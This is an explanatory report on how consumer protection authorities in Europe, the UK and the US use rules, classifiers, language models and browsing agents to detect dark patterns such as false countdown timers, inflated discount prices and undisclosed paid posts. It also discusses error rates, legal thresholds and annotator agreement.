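# Automated monitoring of consumer markets by regulators: transparency, explainability and the legal risk of inaccurate classifiers

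## How consumer authorities find and punish breaches

Consumer authorities are public bodies that enforce the law against misleading and unfair selling. Many of their cases begin with a complaint, but they also use software to search online shops, contracts, prices and social media posts for signs of illegal practices. *AI and Consumer Protection*, a set of slides by Riefa, Gachuiri and Rivas for a United Nations working group, calls this software enforcement technology, or EnfTech, and sorts it by task: detecting, analysing, gathering evidence and carrying out sanctions.

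Consumer authorities enforce the law against traders. Under the consolidated consumer directive (European Union, 2026), a trader is any person or company acting for business purposes, or anyone acting on a trader's behalf. This definition is broad enough to include an influencer who advertises for pay. An infringement is a breach of consumer law that an authority or a court has established, and an alleged breach that neither has established is a suspicion.

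### From a restarted timer to a fine

An online furniture shop might put a countdown clock beside a discounted chair that restarts at zero with the same discount. This is a dark pattern, meaning an interface design that misleads or pressures people into choices they might not otherwise make. Not every dark pattern is illegal, but a false deadline usually is. Two real cases together show how authorities find such practices and fine the businesses responsible. In a Dutch check, software did the searching. An Italian case began with reports from consumers and ended in a penalty.

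Authorities start by giving traders guidance, before they search for breaches. The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) publishes guidelines on protecting online consumers. According to *Game over for dark patterns?*, a commentary by the law firm Stibbe, the guidelines allow a shop to use a countdown timer only if the offer really ends at zero. Officials write such guidance and software adds little to it, but a program can later test whether shops follow a rule this concrete.

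The next step is a sweep, a coordinated check of many traders at once. Officials choose the market and the practice, and software can collect the pages. The European Commission's *Consumer protection* (2023) reports that in January 2023 authorities from 23 member states, Norway and Iceland checked 399 online shops and found manipulative practices on 148 of them. Fake countdown timers appeared on 42, according to the Irish Examiner's *Fake countdown timers and constant nagging*. A few months later ACM, acting alone, ran an automated check of thousands of shops. The difference in scale somewhat overstates the advantage of software, because ACM was looking for one practice that is easy to test for mechanically, while the European network was looking for three, including hidden information.

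Screening means sorting what the sweep has collected. A classifier is software that does this by putting items such as web pages, contract clauses or posts into categories, using either fixed rules or a model that learned from examples. To check a countdown timer, it has to find the clock, record the offer, and return after the deadline to see whether the offer has changed. If the offer is still there, the classifier produces a flag, which is a lead to a possible infringement. ACM found hundreds of timers, and 41 cases in which the offer continued after the clock ran out or a new clock started with the same or a better offer. ACM did not say in its announcement how it had divided the comparison work between software and staff.

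ACM told webshops with misleading timers to stop using them. It warned that fines might follow, as reported in Dutch News' *Clock ticking for webshops showing misleading timers* (2023). ACM later fined the games company Epic, partly because items stayed available after a 24-hour timer ran out.

An authority usually needs more evidence than the web page to punish a trader. In its case against the furniture seller Deghi, the Italian competition authority (AGCM, 2026) captured the company's site on 30 October and again on 3 November 2025, after consumers had reported it. The captures showed a countdown timer running again with the same promotion. A crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, could have made both captures, but it could not have collected the rest of the evidence. AGCM opened a case on 25 November and inspected the company's offices a week later. There the chairman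 said that the countdown could renew monthly, and the inspectors found a message in which an employee proposed timers of 48 hours at most, "to trigger impatience". They also took spreadsheets listing the promotions and their dates.

Officials had to decide whether all this broke the law, and Deghi argued that it did not. The company said that it had extended one promotion, not started new ones, and that thirty days is not a "very limited" period. The argument about extensions has some merit, because European Commission guidance on price reductions allows a trader to prolong a discount if it clearly tells consumers so. AGCM rejected the argument because Deghi had not told consumers it was extending the offer. On the thirty days, AGCM answered that what counts is the untrue statement that the offer will end. A program that compares two captures would also flag a lawful, properly announced extension,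 unless its makers had built it to look for the announcement.

AGCM and Deghi also disagreed about how to interpret Deghi's own records when counting breaches. From one spreadsheet, AGCM concluded that in 2025 Deghi had renewed the timer, at an unchanged price and discount, for between 20% and 30% of its product listings. Deghi replied that the officials had misread the file, because the rows marked as renewals covered every kind of promotion, and it put the share at 10% to 20%. AGCM kept its figure and said the objection essentially confirmed its finding. It added that it did not have to show that anyone had lost money, because the rules are aimed at the danger of misleading people.

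Before the decision, Deghi obtained access to the file twice, had a hearing, offered commitments that AGCM rejected, and answered a formal statement of objections. On 23 June 2026 AGCM banned the practice and fined the company €2 million, about 1% of its 2024 turnover. Deghi had sixty days to appeal to the regional administrative court. Software plays a small part at this stage. Riefa and colleagues list sanction calculators among the tools in use, but in this case AGCM's members themselves weighed the gravity and length of the breach and the company's finances.

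Most traders who attract a regulator's attention never face an investigation. In the United Kingdom, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed more than 400 businesses in 19 sectors, then sent 100 warning letters and opened eight investigations, according to Retail Gazette's *CMA zeroes in on Wayfair*.

The last step is to check again whether businesses comply. The British contribution to the OECD's *Competition and Consumer Policy in Digital Markets* (2026) describes a CMA sweep of businesses that publish customer reviews. The CMA sent advisory letters to 54 firms, 90% of which then improved their policies, and opened investigations into five companies. Software is well suited to rechecking because the existing test only needs to run on the same page again. Officials still decide how to respond to a repeat breach. If Deghi defies the ban, AGCM can impose a new fine of €10,000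 to €10 million, and if it does so repeatedly, AGCM can suspend the business for up to thirty days.

### The rules and the maximum fines

The main EU text is the *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), which member states write into national law. Under its general test, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to appreciably distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. The directive also blacklists practices that are unfair in every case, without any need to show that effect. One is falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very limited time in order to force a quick decision. A proposed Digital Fairness Act and a proposed EU regulation on enforcement may change the rules and the procedure.

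National bodies such as ACM and AGCM do most of the enforcing, but Germany relies on private lawsuits, mostly brought by trader and consumer associations, according to NUS Law's *Enforcing Unfair Competition Law Against AI-Driven Dark Patterns*. The directive requires national law to set a maximum fine of at least 4% of the trader's turnover, or €2 million where the authority has no turnover figure, according to EU Monitor's summary. Italy applies the 4% ceiling to "widespread" infringements, which span several countries, according to Baker McKenzie's *Italy AGCM EUR 2m fine for e-commerce dark patterns* (2026). For domestic cases like Deghi's, fines range from €5,000 to €10 million.

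The British rules are now in the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*. Its list of practices that are always unfair has been in force since 6 April 2025 and includes a near copy of the European ban on false deadlines. The British ban covers a false claim that an offer is open for "a limited time", whereas the European ban says "a very limited time", so Deghi's argument about thirty days would have been weaker under the British wording.

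Since the same date, the CMA has been able to fine traders without going to court. The Act requires more certainty at each stage of a case. The CMA needs reasonable grounds for suspecting an infringement to open an investigation, and reasonable grounds to believe there is one to issue a provisional notice, which the trader can answer in writing or in person. Before it issues a final notice, it must be satisfied that the infringement is real, and it can fine only for past or current practices, not for ones it expects. The maximum fine is £300,000 or 10% of turnover, whichever is higher, and the trader can appeal. The CMA has already fined the AA, which owns two driving schools, £4.2 million for drip pricing (adding unavoidable charges late in a purchase). Other enforcers, such as local Trading Standards services, still have to use the courts. Older CMA cases also continue there. The mattress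 seller Emma Sleep admitted using misleading countdown timers, and on 22 May 2026 the CMA obtained a High Court order confirming the breach (CMA, 2026).

The basic US statute, the FTC Act, has no equivalent black list. Section 5 bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the Federal Trade Commission enforces the ban. The FTC (2025) defines a deceptive practice as a material statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. An unfair practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. A restarting timer would most naturally count as deception. The Commission can issue a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a trader has broken the law. If the trader contests the complaint, an administrative law judge hears the case. The Commission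 can review the judge's decision, and a federal court of appeals can review the Commission's.

The FTC cannot fine a shop for a first breach of section 5 alone, but it can order the shop to stop. A federal court can impose civil penalties only if the trader violated an earlier order, knowingly broke a specific FTC rule, or knew that the Commission had already condemned the same practice in a contested case against someone else. The eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) sets the maximum at $53,088 per violation. That figure normally rises with inflation every January, but the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 adjustment because a government shutdown had left the price data incomplete, as the Federal Maritime Commission explained in *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2026). Until 2021 the FTC also used its power to seek injunctions to get money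 from first-time violators. The Supreme Court stopped that in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, according to a congressional research brief hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

### Flags, errors and who bears them

All these procedures require several decisions between a flag and a penalty, and an example with invented figures helps show why. Suppose a classifier checks 100 shops that use countdown timers. Ten of the timers are false and would prove to be infringements if officials investigated, and the other ninety are genuine.

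| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False timer | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Genuine timer | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The nine lawful shops that the classifier flagged are false positives, and the two infringing shops that it missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 8 out of 17, or 47%. Recall is the share of infringing shops that the classifier flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of lawful shops that it flags, here 9 out of 90, or 10%. The base rate is the share of all checked shops that are infringing, here 10%. The classifier is right about 89 of the 100 shops, but more than half of its flags fall on lawful ones. This happens because there are nine times as many lawful shops as infringing ones, so flagging 10% of the lawful shops produces nine flags, while flagging 80% of the infringing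 shops produces only eight.

Such a tool can still be useful. It is less work to examine seventeen shops than a hundred, and the reduction in work grows with the market. Someone testing a timer by hand must visit each page at least twice, at the right moments, and the shop can change its offers overnight. Regulators can't rely on complaints instead, because a customer who buys before the deadline may never learn that the timer restarted. But software mostly shifts the bottleneck from finding breaches to pursuing them. Practitioners told Rossi and Parkin (2026, *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law*) that regulators can pursue comparatively few cases.

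A false positive harms a trader when officials act on it without finding the mistake. The trader has to answer questions, hand over records and perhaps receive inspectors, and at worst it is fined for legal conduct. Its name may also become public well before any finding. The CMA may name a business when it opens an investigation, as it did in *Wayfair* (2025), a case about whether the homeware retailer's time-limited sales ended when they were supposed to. It stressed that it had reached no conclusion, but the trade press still had the name. If the CMA drops a case it has announced, it must publish that too. The FTC generally keeps its investigations confidential, which spares a lawful trader most of this publicity.

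False negatives are harder to detect because no one investigates a shop that the software has wrongly cleared. Its customers keep buying under a false deadline, and competitors that price honestly lose sales to it. Deghi's practice lasted from January 2024 to the end of December 2025 and stopped only after AGCM had opened its case.

An authority can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. If the classifier in the table flagged shops on weaker signs, it might catch the two it missed, but it would probably flag more than nine lawful ones. How many false flags to accept depends on what officials do with a flag, because an advisory letter is a small burden on a lawful shop and an inspection is a much larger one.

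## Choosing what to automate: the tools authorities use

Consumer authorities use software for jobs ranging from reading the code of web pages to sorting posts on internet forums. The simplest method is a fixed rule, which an official writes and a program applies. ACM has one for heating networks, where it caps what suppliers may charge. According to the Algorithm Register's *Consumer and Market Authority*, a list of ACM's software in a Dutch government register, the cap depends on details of the connection, such as whether the supplier delivers only heat or cold as well. Once the program has the right cap, it only has to compare the supplier's price with it, and a supplier who disputes the result can redo the calculation.

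Rules cost little and are predictable, but they match only what they specify. A rule that searches for the words "offer ends in" will miss "last chance tonight", and a trader who learns of the rule can reword the page. Some rules avoid this problem by using statistics. ACM has one method that identifies energy tariffs much higher than those of comparable products, and another that helps it decide which of these outliers to investigate. An outlier may have a good explanation. The first method also misses overcharging when every supplier overcharges by about the same amount, because no tariff stands out.

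A learned classifier works from examples. People label a few hundred or a few thousand items as showing a practice or not, and the program adjusts itself until its output mostly matches the labels. It can then recognise wordings that nobody thought to list. But it needs many examples, so it tends to be weakest on new or rare practices, where there are few.

An authority can start using a large language model without any labelled examples. The model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text that follows instructions in ordinary language, so an official can describe a practice in a paragraph and ask whether a page contains it. Officials can quickly adapt it to look for a new practice, and it copes well with odd phrasing and foreign languages. However, it may answer the same question differently on different days, and its supplier may replace it with another version. It also reduces the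 need for labelled examples less than it first appears to, because an authority that wants to know how often the model is wrong still needs people to label a set of pages by hand.

### Web pages and contracts in Poland

Poland's Office of Competition and Consumer Protection, UOKiK (2026), has described in some detail how it is building a tool to detect dark patterns. The project began in 2023 with EU funding. Staff first reviewed more than 300 websites, mostly online shops, to find the most common dark patterns, and used consumer complaints to see which sectors had the most dark patterns. They then extracted the source code fragments that produce the manipulative elements from 100 sites where they had found dark patterns. Both sets of material went into training the tool.

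Source code is a useful input because it can reveal things a screenshot cannot. For example, a countdown timer may run on a script that sets a new deadline for each visitor, 24 hours after they open the page. An authority can learn this from the script without waiting a day to see whether the timer resets. But a browser receives only part of a shop's code. If the trader's server sets the deadline, the code on the page may look the same for a false timer as for a genuine one.

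The 100 sites all contained dark patterns, but a classifier also needs lawful examples. If its training data includes timers only on manipulative pages, it may flag every timer as suspicious. The wider set of 300 sites probably includes some pages without dark patterns, but UOKiK does not say how many.

UOKiK also studied how people react to these designs by tracking participants' eye movements, facial expressions and brain activity while they looked at marketing material, and by running an online survey that simulated shopping. Of the survey respondents, 53% said a message that a promotion was ending had influenced them to buy something, 51% said the same of a message about limited stock, and 45% of a countdown timer. Such self-reports are not always reliable, and they don't show that the messages were illegal, since a genuine deadline also hurries people. This research can help an authority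 decide which practices to look for first, but a program can't use it to identify false timers.

Before building its own tool, UOKiK tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4, a large language model, could find dark patterns using the project's guidelines. UOKiK used the pilot in designing the current tool, which combines page layout analysis, findings from the behavioural research and source code inspection. Its announcement contains no scores from the pilot. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and newer models are far more capable, so even full results would be a poor guide to what a language model could do for the office now. In March 2026, UOKiK still had to test and present the tool and write guidelines on using AI in its work. It has not described what staff will do with the tool's flags, though its president, Tomasz Chróstny, has said that AI will not take over the office's role.

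UOKiK has a separate tool, called ARBUZ, for detecting unfair clauses in standard contracts. It scans the text of a contract and flags clauses that resemble ones already found to be unfair. Lawyers then read those clauses in context and decide whether to take the matter further. Unfair clauses are easier for a learned classifier to detect than dark patterns because all the evidence is in one document, the text does not change during the analysis, and decades of rulings against unfair terms provide examples.

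Reading contract clauses faster does not produce a matching increase in cases. In 2025 UOKiK opened 16 proceedings on potentially unfair contract clauses and issued three decisions, two of which imposed fines totalling just over PLN 7 million.

### Forum posts in the Netherlands

ACM's automated check of countdown timers searched shop pages for one practice. Another ACM tool, in use since July 2024, scans what people write online about digital markets. According to ACM's *Detection and monitoring algorithm Digital Economy*, ACM built the tool because consumers and businesses send it few reports about these markets, while people discuss their problems on many other websites.

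The tool has two parts. The first applies a fixed rule, tagging every message that contains a search term the inspectors have chosen. Inspectors can then filter the tagged messages on a dashboard by date, source or further search terms. The second part looks for subjects that nobody has specified. It uses a language model to turn each message into a series of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups messages whose numbers are close together. This could reveal a cluster of posts about, say, a subscription that customers can't cancel before any inspector has thought to search for it.

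A forum post is weaker evidence of an infringement than a flag on a shop page would be, because it is one person's account and may be mistaken, out of date or written by a competitor. The tool's output does not lead to action by itself. ACM's inspectors check whether the information is relevant and reliable, and investigate further if they see a need. A fairly high rate of irrelevant messages is tolerable because an inspector loses only a minute reading a useless post, and the trader named in it never hears about it.

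ACM is likely to add to these tools. In Digital Government's *How to gain more insight into your own algorithms?* (2026), board member Martijn Ridderbos said that the team responsible for data and algorithms was becoming a full directorate and was increasingly building its own software to detect market problems. ACM also uses a language model to summarise reports and decisions for its staff. An error in a summary can mislead an official, but it does not single out a trader.

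### Simulated shopping in the United Kingdom

The CMA has made the strongest public commitment to AI agents, which are systems that take an instruction in ordinary language, plan how to carry it out and act on the plan, for instance by clicking through a website. In its March 2026 blog post *AI and collusion*, the CMA said it was using such agents to find possible breaches of consumer law across the economy and to direct its enforcement to where it would have most effect. The CMA's *Annual plan 2026 to 2027* also describes an "Internet Lab", which imitates a customer's path through a website and makes a forensic-standard record of what appears, for use in live cases.

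Some breaches are visible only to someone who goes through the whole purchase. In the drip-pricing case against the AA's driving schools, a £3 booking fee appeared late in the purchase. A crawler that saved only the first page would have recorded a price that looked normal. An agent could choose a lesson, continue to the payment page and compare the total there with the first price. It could also make new kinds of error, such as flagging a lawful shop because it accepted an optional extra and recorded it as compulsory. The CMA has not said that its agents or its lab found the AA case.

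The CMA also has not said how many traders its agents have found. It does not claim that the agents identified any of the businesses it investigated or wrote to, although readers may infer this because the blog post mentions its eight investigations and 100 letters directly after describing the agents. Its OECD contribution describes the sweep of review publishers without mentioning software. The CMA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* reports that the authority investigated 14 businesses and sent 159 advisory and warning letters in the year to March 2026. The report has only a few lines on the CMA's own use of AI, including a statement that new agentic tools help identify consumer harms at scale.

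The CMA is clearer about the limits of the software's role. It describes the work as a complement to legal and economic analysis, not a replacement for it, and its technical staff work alongside lawyers and economists. This does not show how much of the agents' output the lawyers accept.

### A shared laboratory, and a task for people

Small authorities may not be able to afford their own monitoring tools. The European Commission runs a shared laboratory, the EU eLab, which gives national consumer authorities common tools for online investigations. Sharing makes most sense for tasks that are the same everywhere, such as visiting web pages and storing their contents. It also lets authorities in several countries examine the same trader in the same way. The legal judgement is harder to share, because national authorities and courts still have to apply the rules to the facts.

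Judging whether environmental claims are misleading is difficult to automate. In a sweep of such claims published in March 2023, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) reviewed 247 businesses and found claims that concerned it at 57% of them. A program can easily find the word "sustainable" on a page, but whether the word misleads depends on what the company does, and the evidence for that is mostly not on the page. Software could have helped to collect the claims, but an officer still has to ask what supports each one.

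### What the authorities have not measured in public

The authorities give no error rates in their own accounts of these tools, including UOKiK's announcement, the CMA's blog post and ACM's description of its tool for online posts. The CMA writes of detection at "unprecedented pace and scale" but gives no figures for either.

ACM reported that its timer check found 41 unlawful cases among hundreds of timers, but this figure counts only the successes. To calculate precision, we would also need to know how many timers the software flagged before staff removed the mistakes. To calculate recall, someone would need to have examined a sample of the timers it passed. The authorities may well have such figures internally. Researchers have measured the accuracy of comparable detectors, but on test pages that differ from those an authority scans.

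Without these figures, it is hard to judge Christine Riefa's warning that careless use of AI can cause under-enforcement, so that an authority with more technology protects consumers less. Riefa is a professor of consumer law and a leading figure in the EnfTech project, which has collected 18 case studies of enforcement technology. These are enough to show the range of tools, but not how often such projects fail.

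Even if the software works correctly, an authority that has a good detector for countdown timers will find timers, and its officers will spend their time on them. The three largest consumer fines that UOKiK imposed in 2025 were for practices that a program scanning shop pages for timers and pre-ticked boxes would not have found. Bank Pekao had obstructed customers who were entitled to suspend mortgage payments. The phone company P4 had withdrawn a discount from customers who paid late. The owner of the Biedronka supermarkets had promised "100% moneyback as a voucher" under conditions far more complicated than the advertising suggested. Together these fines came to about PLN 331 million, over 60% of the year's total for such fines, although the Pekao and Biedronka decisions are not final.

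The other danger is that officials will assume a shop is compliant because the software did not flag it. If the software misses a fifth of false timers, the shops using them will appear more compliant after the scan than before, and an officer with a doubtful complaint about one of them may set it aside. Neither problem is a reason to avoid automation. An authority can reserve staff time for cases that no program will find, and it can refuse to treat unflagged shops as cleared. Both measures cost money that the software may have been meant to save.

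### Sorting complaints

An authority can avoid some of this by choosing carefully which tasks to automate. A working group of UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, has published a guide to doing so, the *Checklist for consumer protection agencies deploying Artificial Intelligence*. UOKiK and El Salvador's consumer authority drafted it, and Riefa was one of the two coordinators. Its first three steps are to define the problem, ask whether AI is the right tool, and set clear goals. For the second step, UNCTAD recommends comparing the costs and benefits of AI with those of traditional methods, and checking that good data exist and that the law allows the use. It also suggests scoring each possible use for impact, feasibility, data readiness and risk.

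An authority considering AI to sort complaints needs a more precise definition of the problem than "too many complaints". In 2025 UOKiK received 38,742 reports on consumer matters and opened 134 preliminary investigations, or one for every 289 reports. If an officer needed five minutes to read and label each report, the whole year's reports would take around 3,200 hours, roughly the work of two people in an office of 640. If the aim is only to save reading time, AI would offer little benefit and would bring costs for maintenance, security and training.

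A better reason to use software is that no single officer reads enough reports to see the pattern. UOKiK receives reports at its headquarters and eight branch offices. Twenty people might complain about the same subscription over six months, in different words and to different offices, with no officer reading more than three of the complaints. A fixed rule can link some of these reports by grouping them by company name or web address. A language model can help with the rest by linking complaints such as "they keep charging me" and "there is no way to cancel", which may describe the same practice even when the customers name different websites belonging to one trader.

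An authority could also train a classifier on its years of old complaints and the record of what officers did with them. These records reflect the authority's past priorities. If officers seldom opened cases about subscriptions, the classifier will learn to rank subscription complaints low, and it may do the same with complaints about a practice that did not exist five years ago. This can lead directly to the under-enforcement that Riefa describes. The problem would also be hard to notice, because officers would see fewer of the complaints that could prove the ranking wrong.

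UNCTAD's example of a measurable goal is having AI sort complaints by priority within a certain time, but a program that sorted them at random would also meet that goal. A better target would be that 95% of the complaints officers consider urgent reach an officer within one working day. To check this, officers would have to read a random sample of the low-ranked complaints every month and count the urgent ones. The checklist does recommend tracking accuracy, speed and user satisfaction, with a review every three months. For reports to the public, however, it suggests figures such as the number of cases reviewed or the time saved, which would not reveal a bad ranking.

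Using software to rank complaints poses little risk to traders as long as an officer reads the complaint before anyone contacts the trader. Most of the risk falls on consumers whose complaints the software ranks too low.

### Detecting false discounts

False discounts are a stronger candidate for automation, but authorities again need to define the problem first, because traders can mislead people about discounts in several ways. EU rules generally require a shop that announces a price reduction to show the lowest price of the previous 30 days. UOKiK fined the online fashion retailer Zalando nearly PLN 31 million over this rule, in a decision that is not final. Zalando omitted the earlier price on some pages and in advertisements, and the earlier prices it did show were not always accurate. Biedronka's voucher promotion misled people in a different way, by hiding its conditions.

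A program can check for a missing price in a single visit to the page. To find unclear conditions, a person, or possibly a language model, has to read the terms and compare them with the advertisement. Detecting an inaccurate price requires a record of earlier prices. In an invented example, a coat costs €80 on 1 November. The shop raises the price to €120 on 10 November, and on 28 November it advertises the coat at €90, "down from €120". The advertised discount is 25%, but the customer pays €10 more than at the start of the month.

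To catch an inflated "before" price, a program has to record the price every day for 30 days. It then compares the lowest recorded price with the "before" price on the page, which doesn't require AI, and raises a flag if the "before" price is higher.

Checking 20 products at each of 50 shops every day for 30 days takes 30,000 page visits. At a minute each, a person would need 500 hours, including weekend work, whereas a crawler can easily handle 1,000 pages a day. The cost–benefit comparison therefore favours automation even in a small sweep, but the only tools needed are a crawler and simple subtraction.

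Companies have shown that large-scale price tracking is feasible. Apify's *How web scraping, AI, and the European Commission have come together* describes a non-profit project, Hlídač shopů ("Shop Watcher"), in which Apify and two other firms have monitored Czech online shops every November since about 2018. Apify sells web-scraping software and so has a commercial interest in promoting the method. An authority would still have to test it on the shops in its own market.

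AI may help with limited parts of the task. Shops lay out their pages differently, and a language model can find the "before" price on a page where a fixed rule fails. It can also help decide whether two listings are the same product. Errors in these steps matter more than mistimed visits because they can lead the authority to accuse an honest shop. If the crawler misses the only day on which the coat cost €80, the lowest price it has recorded will be too high, and the authority may miss a false discount but will not accuse an honest shop. If the crawler instead mistakes the children's version of the coat, at €80, for the adult one, it will flag a genuine discount on the adult coat as false. An authority worried about lawful traders should therefore check product matching first, and one worried about missed breaches should make the crawler visit more often.

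An authority might set goals that require a recorded price on at least 28 of the 30 days for nearly all products, and require officers to confirm eight out of ten flags when they look at the saved pages. A target for the number of flags would be a mistake, because the team could reach it by matching products more loosely.

The goals also determine when monitoring must start. An authority that wants to check the Black Friday sales at the end of November has to choose its shops and products and have the crawler running by late October. If it starts on the day of the sale, it will have no price history of its own and will have to request the traders' records or find another source.

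## Turning a legal rule into something software can detect

A program can find an inflated "before" price by subtraction because the rule on earlier prices is close to a formula. Few rules in consumer law are like this, so for most other practices someone first has to turn the legal wording into questions that a person could answer by looking at a web page. If they do this badly, the software can recognise every design correctly and still be wrong about which ones break the law.

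Much research on automated detection starts from catalogues of dark patterns. Researchers train a classifier to recognise designs such as countdown timers, low-stock messages and pre-selected options, then score it on how often it names the right design. But these designs are not always misleading, since a timer can be genuine and stock can really be low. According to Kitson (2026), in *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics*, the European Commission says that more than 80% of popular shopping sites and apps contain manipulative marketing tactics. Some of these sites and apps may be lawful, so a classifier that flagged them all would do little to narrow a regulator's search for breaches.

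Rossi and Parkin interviewed only nine practitioners in early 2025, three of them from consumer agencies. The practitioners similarly complained that they needed evidence that a trader had breached a particular legal provision, and that the name of a design did not provide it. Rossi and Parkin recommend that toolmakers explicitly link each design to the violation it may amount to. The difficulty of doing this depends mostly on the provision's wording.

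### Specific bans and open tests

The European ban on false deadlines is specific because an official can establish each part of it from facts about the shop and its offer. The phrase "very limited time" is open to dispute, as Deghi showed, but a team can work around this by having the software flag timers of up to, say, three days and send longer ones to a lawyer.

An open legal test requires a judgement about people. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a false or deceptive statement is misleading if it is likely to lead the average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Under the directive's preamble, this consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, the test is not statistical, and courts and authorities must use their own judgement. So even a good survey of shoppers would not settle whether a statement is misleading. A classifier trained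 on past decisions can at best predict how officials would judge a page.

The legal benchmark of the average consumer is in dispute. In its checklist *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, asks lawmakers to update the definition to reflect how vulnerable anyone can be online. If they did, officials might need to relabel a page they had labelled lawful, even if the page had not changed.

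Courts sometimes turn a broad legal test into something a program can check. EU data protection law requires consent to be an "unambiguous indication" of what the user wants. In a case that Rossi and Parkin cite, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a website cannot obtain consent with a pre-ticked box, so a program can now look for such boxes.

### A timer, a low-stock message and a paid post

The table breaks three practices into the elements that an authority has to establish under the current directive.

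| Practice | Legal element | What the page shows | What the trader's records show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown timer | The shop says the offer will end very soon | The clock and its wording | Not needed |
| | The statement is false | The offer before and after the deadline | The promotion schedule |
| | The aim is to force a quick decision | The design, from which officials can infer an aim | Internal messages |
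| Low-stock message | The shop says few items are left | The message | Not needed |
| | The statement is false or deceptive | Signs only | Stock at that moment |
| | It is likely to change the average consumer's decision | Wording and position; the rest is judgement | Possibly the shop's own sales tests |
| Unlabelled paid post | The person posting acts for business purposes | Signs only | Contracts, payments, free products |
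| | Neither the post nor its context reveals this | The whole post, including sound and images | Not needed |
| | Hiding it is likely to change the average consumer's decision | Content and audience; the rest is judgement | Possibly campaign results |

The hard part of checking the timer is deciding what counts as the same offer. Suppose a shop advertises a lamp at 20% off until midnight. If the lamp is still 20% off the next morning, the deadline was false. If it is 25% off, customers who hurried paid more than those who waited, and ACM counted cases like this too. But if the discount has dropped to 15%, the advertised offer did end, even though the lamp is still on sale. A program that checks only for a discount after the deadline would flag all three cases. A suitable label would be "timer expired, same or better terms still available". This describes what the program detected, and an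 official can then examine the shop's purpose and any properly announced extension.

"Only 2 left" is harder to check because its truth depends on the shop's stock. The current blacklist has no entry specifically for stock messages, so an authority will often have to rely on the general rule against misleading statements, which covers false information about availability. A program can look for signs that the number is false, such as a count that is still 2 after a month of daily visits, or a basket that accepts ten of the same lamp. Both signs have innocent explanations, since the lamp may sell slowly and the shop may take back orders. Code that sets the number by picking at random between 1 and 5 is much stronger evidence.

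A true number can also mislead. If a shop has two lamps on the shelf and 500 arriving tomorrow, its stock message is correct, but some customers will hurry to buy for no reason. Whether the message breaks the law then depends on the open test. The software can therefore assign the label "low-stock message present" and, where it has found one of these signs, "number looks unreliable". It has no basis for the label "false low-stock message" until someone compares the number with the stock records, which is possible only if the program has saved the exact product, size and time.

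A paid post usually doesn't show the central fact, which is that someone paid for it. Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing*, give the example of an Instagram post about blue eye make-up that tags several cosmetics brands. Nobody can tell from the text whether the brands paid for the post or the writer simply likes the products and wants to tell followers which ones they used.

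A program has to check several places before it can report that a disclosure is missing, because an influencer may disclose a payment in the caption, on the image, through the platform's own label or aloud in a video. A program that reads only captions will flag someone who said "this video is sponsored" in the first five seconds. If a program checks all these places and finds nothing, it can label the post "looks promotional, no disclosure found" rather than "hidden advertisement", since it has not established that the influencer was paid.

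### How people make the labels, and where they disagree

A learned classifier needs labelled examples. To produce them, a lawyer or researcher usually writes instructions, and two or more annotators label the same items without seeing each other's answers. The team then compares the labels and settles disagreements by discussion or by asking another expert. The classifier is trained on some of the labelled examples and tested on the rest.

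Annotators often disagree about whether a post is sponsored. In *Closing the Loop* (2023), Bertaglia and colleagues gave annotators short explanations from ChatGPT that pointed out phrases suggesting advertising. They found that the annotators then agreed more often and labelled more accurately. The gain in accuracy is better evidence that the explanations helped than the gain in agreement is, because people who read the same hint may agree even when it is wrong.

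In a more recent study, Gui and colleagues had two experts sort 551 posts into hidden advertisements and ordinary posts. All the posts were by influencers in a Dutch public register and lacked a legally sufficient disclosure. A third expert decided the cases on which the first two disagreed or were unsure. The first two agreed on 92.64% of posts, excluding the 10.34% that were uncertain. If both percentages refer to the same 551 posts, about 57 were uncertain and the experts disagreed on about 36 others, so roughly one post in six needed the third expert.

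Raw agreement can make labels look better than they are, because two people who both say "ordinary post" nearly every time will agree on nearly everything. Krippendorff's alpha, the statistic that Gui and colleagues report, corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the annotators agreed no more than if someone had randomly shuffled their labels among the posts. Suppose two annotators label 100 posts and disagree on eight. If they both call 46 posts advertisements and 46 ordinary, chance alone would make them disagree about half the time, and alpha is 0.84. If they both call just one post an advertisement and 91 ordinary, chance alone would make them disagree about 10% of the time, and alpha falls to 0.16. They agree on 92% of posts in both cases, but in the second they agree on only one of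 the nine posts that either of them called an advertisement.

Alpha was 0.74 for the two experts, and would probably have been lower with the uncertain cases included. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised relying on labels only at 0.80 or above and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. In the same study, two legally trained assistants checked a sample of a language model's explanations for errors. They agreed 89.29% of the time, but their alpha was only 0.37.

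The meaning of a disagreement between annotators depends on its cause. If they disagree about whether a timer restarted, they can check the saved pages and see who was mistaken. If they disagree about whether a post is paid, there is a right answer, but neither of them can see it, and more training will not help much. They can also agree and be wrong, since both may mistake an enthusiastic customer for a paid promoter. If they disagree about whether a design would mislead the average consumer, there may be no settled answer until a court gives one.

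In that last case there is no single answer to measure accuracy against. A classifier that scores 90% has matched the labels the team adopted 90% of the time. If the team had asked a different third expert to settle the disputes, the same software might have scored 87% or 93%.

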